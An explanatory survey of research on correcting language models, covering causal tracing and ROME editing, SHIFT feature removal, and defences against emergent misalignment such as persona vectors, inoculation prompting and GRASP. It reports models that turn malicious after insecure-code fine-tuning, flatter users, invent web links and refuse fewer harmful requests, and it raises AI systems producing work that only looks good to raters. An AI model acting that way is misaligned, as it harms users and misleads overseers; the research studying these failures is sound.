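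A correction that enters the calculation may not improve the result. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model whose two parts learned together, with little weight on getting the concepts right. Replacing the first part's concept estimates with the true values slightly increased the model's error, because the second part had learned to work with estimates that no longer matched the concepts' names very well. Training the two parts separately made corrections more effective, but the model was slightly less accurate without them. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same x-ray and bird images, results depend heavily on how much weight training gives to the concepts.

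Later researchers identified a related problem called leakage. Dembinsky and colleagues cite it as another case where controlling the visible explanation does not control what the model uses. A concept estimate is usually a number rather than a yes or no, so it can carry extra information. A mail sorter might estimate the concept "mentions sports equipment" at 0.90 for Bob's messages and 0.95 for Carol's. A user would read both as a yes, but the second part of the sorter could use the difference to tell who wrote the message.

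The first part of a concept model is still an ordinary neural network, and it can take shortcuts. It might detect bone spurs partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The radiologist can correct the estimate for one patient, but the model will make the same mistake on the next image with that mark. To correct the model itself, somebody has to retrain the part that detects spurs, usually on more x-rays with the right label.

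## Whether finding where a behaviour is computed helps to change it

When a concept model detects bone spurs badly, its developers know which part to retrain, because they built that part to detect spurs. Nobody assigns jobs to the parts of a language model, so its developers may first have to find where it computes the behaviour they want to change, just as mechanics and programmers usually locate a fault before repairing it. Researchers have tested this mainly on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

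### Tracing a fact and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to the internal values it passes on. Causal tracing estimates which layers carry the information about a fact:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal values. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the values that stand for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
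3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded values in a few neighbouring layers. Do this for each group of layers in turn, and see how much of the lost probability comes back.

The tracing effect is the share that comes back:

(restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy).

If restoring one group of layers raises the probability to 0.46, the effect is 0.459 ÷ 0.922, or about 50%.

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it states a new fact. Developers could use it to correct facts that are wrong or out of date. Researchers usually test it with false facts, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, so that they can be sure the answer came from the edit. ROME, which Kevin Meng and others introduced in 2022, changes the weights in a single layer. They averaged causal tracing results over many facts to decide which layer to edit. In GPT-J, a language model with 28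 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

### The first direct test

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a fact within a model shows where to edit it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce correctly. Causal tracing placed many of them well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the traced location mattered for editing, editing layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing placed there.

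The researchers edited each fact at nine layers. They measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing effect and the success of the edit were almost unrelated.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing might be a better guide to other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, using four more tasks and three more editing methods. In the task most like causal tracing, the model had to give the true answer even with noise added to the subject's name. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer explained, alone and together with the tracing effect.

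| Task | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a new fact | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Give the answer that noise had produced | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase a fact | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make a known fact more probable | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
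| Give the true answer despite noise | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even in the last task, where it helped most, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

A weakness of the main result is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the result was similar when the researchers tested whether edits carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. In that test, the choice of layer accounted for 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%. The result was also similar when they kept only the 74 facts that tracing placed in a few layers.

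The experiments covered short English statements of fact and two fairly small models, so other kinds of behaviour might give different results.

### Why location and editing come apart

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the answer. Because each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, a strong edit in one layer may override the information from several others. Similarly, a developer could stop the mail sorter from misfiling Bob's messages by adding a final step that moves them, wherever the original fault was.

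They also credit tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject's name matters. ROME works better when it targets that token.

Another possible explanation is that causal tracing is too unstable to locate a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied it to three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two phrasings of the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few prompts, but a method whose result can shift by eight layers when the wording changes is a poor guide to which single layer to edit.

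Causal tracing may also find the wrong stage of recall. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from later ones that extract the answer. It suggests that tracing methods favour components with a direct effect on the output, and that edits to the lookup stage should be more robust. If developers block only one way of extracting dangerous knowledge from a model, an attacker might find another. An edit could therefore score highly on Hase and colleagues' measure without removing the knowledge.

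Layers may instead be too large a unit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) picks out individual neurons. It reports more successful edits and less damage to similar facts than methods that rely on causal tracing, but with some loss of fluency in the model's text. This is the best evidence in this section that a more precise location helps with editing facts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. These figures compare whole layers, so even LLaDA's doesn't show that tracing a particular fact helps to edit it.

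### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often take a successful edit as proof that they have found where a model computes something. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether this inference holds for truthfulness. Earlier researchers had searched a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and picked the 16 whose values best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting the values in those heads made the model more truthful.

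At first, Wang and Veitch's results supported the earlier work, because the same kind of shift often had no noticeable effect when they applied it to 16 heads chosen at random. But that method of choosing the shift was far from the best available. When they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training across the whole model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five worked equally well alone. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

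A successful edit shows that one place in a model can control a behaviour, but many other places may be able to control it too. This fits the idea that one layer can override others. It is also encouraging for people who want to correct models without understanding them, since ordinary training produced effective edits in places that nobody had reason to choose.

To properly check a method of locating knowledge, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is stored, because comparing two methods' results shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) fixes which weights will store certain information before the model sees it, so researchers can check whether methods for removing information target the right weights.

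### Removing features from a classifier

Instead of looking for the layer that stores a fact, a person can look for the cues that a decision depends on. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method called SHIFT for doing this. It uses the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's answers.
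2. For each important feature, look at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that are irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier without them.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that used values from a small language model to decide whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 most important features irrelevant, including those that promoted words associated with women.

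They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table also includes a simpler correction from *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The correction was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then train a classifier on what was left.

| Correction | Professions correct | Correct in the worst of the four groups |
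|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT worked well without any examples of male nurses or female professors. The person who chose which features to remove also judged well. A program that used the balanced data to choose 55 features to remove matched SHIFT's overall accuracy, but it got only 62.9% right in the group where it did worst. SHIFT depended on readable features, since the researchers could make sense of almost none of the model's individual neurons.

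But deleting the words worked as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it did not require looking inside the model. The comparison slightly favours deletion, because the deletion classifier used values from a different layer. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave 86.5%. Still, much of SHIFT's success came from features tied to particular words. Removing just ten features from the very start of the model gave 85.6%.

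Someone using SHIFT could discover that gender is the problem while reading the features, whereas a person must already know this to delete gendered words. The experiment didn't test this potential advantage, because the researchers had created the problem themselves.

### Unwanted lessons from fine-tuning

Developers face a similar problem when they fine-tune a language model on a narrow task and it learns something else as well. In 2025, Betley and others found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when they presented the same code as an educational example. The model apparently learned from the training data to behave like a malicious character as well as to write insecure code.

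Casademunt and colleagues (2025) responded with concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept, then remove those directions throughout training so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two versions of the method, apparently taken from the original paper. In a model with 32 billion weights, ordinary training on insecure code made 4.0% of coherent answers to general questions misaligned. The two versions reduced this to 0.5% and 2.4%. They also reduced how often the model produced the insecure code it was meant to learn, from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%.

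Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, does not require anyone to identify the unwanted concept. It trains the model once, finds the strongest single direction in which the weights changed, and discards that model. It then retrains the original model, removing the part of each update that lies along that direction. In a simplified model with two weights, where the unwanted direction involves only the first, an update that would change the weights by 3 and 1 would instead change them by 0 and 1.

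The method assumes that the unwanted lesson is much the same in every example, while the task is varied. Suppose the unwanted lesson pulls on the weights with an average strength *s*, and the task pulls with a strength *m* spread evenly over *r* directions. With enough data, the match between the direction that GRASP finds and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − 2*m* ÷ (*s*√*r*).

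If *s* is ten times *m* and *r* is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the task has a stronger effect than the unwanted lesson, GRASP may remove part of the task instead.

On the insecure code, GRASP eliminated the misaligned answers and kept the task score at 92.3%. A version that used labelled examples to find the direction did worse. It reduced misalignment to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but misalignment rose to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model learned the same character in other directions.

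In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, while removing the same direction from the activations during training reduced them to 1.3%. The two methods differed by only about six answers out of 800, which could easily be chance.

In a third test, fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts made a model's political answers more right-leaning. GRASP more than halved this shift. It also raised the quality of the model's financial advice from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5, but the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP only with ordinary training and other methods that use the model's internals, so these tests do not show whether another method that doesn't use them could have done as well.

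### Persona vectors against simpler methods

Chen and others proposed persona vectors in 2025. To make one for evil, researchers ask a model questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. They average the model's activations under each set of instructions, and the difference between the averages is the persona vector. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards evil answers, training is less likely to change the weights in that direction.

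Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this method with several that do not use a model's activations:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model.
- Adding safe examples mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data. The researchers either picked these at random or chose answers that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did.
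- Inoculation prompting tells the model to be evil during training and leaves out the instruction afterwards.

They trained a model with 7 billion weights on four harmful datasets. They also trained a smaller model on ordinary maths problems, rewarding right answers, to see whether the defences hindered useful learning. It solved 66.3% of the problems before training. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four harmful datasets.

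| Defence | Reduction in misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Maths accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 90.7% |
| Persona vector | 96.6% | 4% | 38.3% or 66.0% |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 1% | 87.7% |
| Random safe examples | 87.2% | 18% | 91.3% |
| Chosen safe examples | 94.3% | 13% | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.4% | 14% | 91.0% |

The persona vector reduced misalignment most, but the chosen examples came within about two points of it, and each result comes from a single training run. The persona vector also left the model more coherent. However, it stopped the smaller model from learning any maths, and at the higher of two strengths it made the model much worse than before training. The KL penalty prevented a model from learning algebra in which the symbols had new meanings.

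Kaczér and colleagues conclude that choosing safe examples is the best method overall. They developed the method themselves, but the table largely supports their conclusion. It uses only the probabilities that models give to answers, but it requires first training misaligned models for comparison.

Inoculation prompting is the closest equivalent to a persona vector, because it supplies the unwanted trait in words. Tan and others, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that one sentence calling the model malicious and evil substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. Wichers and others, in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), note that developers need only change the prompt to use it. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-weight model but much less so in a smaller one, so a persona vector may be worth the extra effort when the prompt is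 too weak.

### Finding unwanted lessons before training

All these corrections began with a known problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used a model's internals to look for problems in Dolci, a public dataset of paired answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. A model trained on such pairs learns to write more like the preferred answers, including in ways nobody intended.

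The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. Across the dataset, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. For patterns limited to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%.

The search found several problems that nobody had planted or expected, and training confirmed them. Some pairs rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and models did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. Others taught the model to flatter people with speculative ideas about physics, or to add web links on sensitive subjects. Nearly all of these links were invented. The dataset is plain text, so another language model might have found some of the same patterns by reading it.

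To correct the problems, Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering the data, steering the activations, inoculation prompting and changing the reward. The last method subtracts a score for the unwanted concept:

new reward = reward − λ × concept score.

Suppose an answer full of bold text has a reward of 3 and a bold-text score of 2, while a plain answer has a reward of 2 and a bold-text score of 0. With λ = 1, their new rewards are 1 and 2, so training now favours the plain answer.

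Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it did so in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so here a method that used the model's internals did better than one that used only words.

The corrections worked less well on narrower problems. The researchers tried to remove four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including the flattery about physics, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They suspect the other three were too closely tied to other things the model had learned. Formatting habits were also tied together, so training a model to use less bold text often reduced its use of emojis and tables.

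### What the successes have in common

In the successful corrections, researchers targeted what internal values represent or how training changes them, and did not first have to find where the model stores a particular fact. They checked each correction by testing the model's behaviour, so none depended on a complete account of how the model worked.

In most cases, people already knew what they wanted to remove. Anyone who can write the instructions for an "evil" persona vector can also write an inoculation prompt or collect examples of good behaviour. Using the model's internals is then just another way to apply a correction, and it sometimes works better and sometimes worse than the alternatives. Internals are more useful when nobody knows what is wrong, and the search of Dolci is the strongest evidence for this. GRASP can also remove an unwanted lesson that nobody has named, but it was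 tested on datasets that already had a known or deliberately created problem.

In these cases, the original training data also could not separate the good cue from the bad one. Every nurse in Marks and colleagues' data was a woman, and every example of insecure code came from the same malicious character. When researchers could get better data, they had less need to use the model's internals. Training on balanced biographies gave the same accuracy as SHIFT with retraining, and using chosen safe examples for about 5% of the training data reduced misalignment nearly as much as a persona vector did.

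Sometimes nobody can get that data, as with the pneumonia patients whom doctors could not ethically leave untreated. Marks and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which an AI system learns from the approval of people who cannot tell whether its work is good or only looks good. The Alignment Forum post proposes testing SHIFT on this distinction because removing gender from short biographies is too easy a test. The new test would be much harder, because no list of words separates good work from work that only looks good, and the two may be as closely tied together inside the model as the habits that Bhalla and colleagues could not separate.
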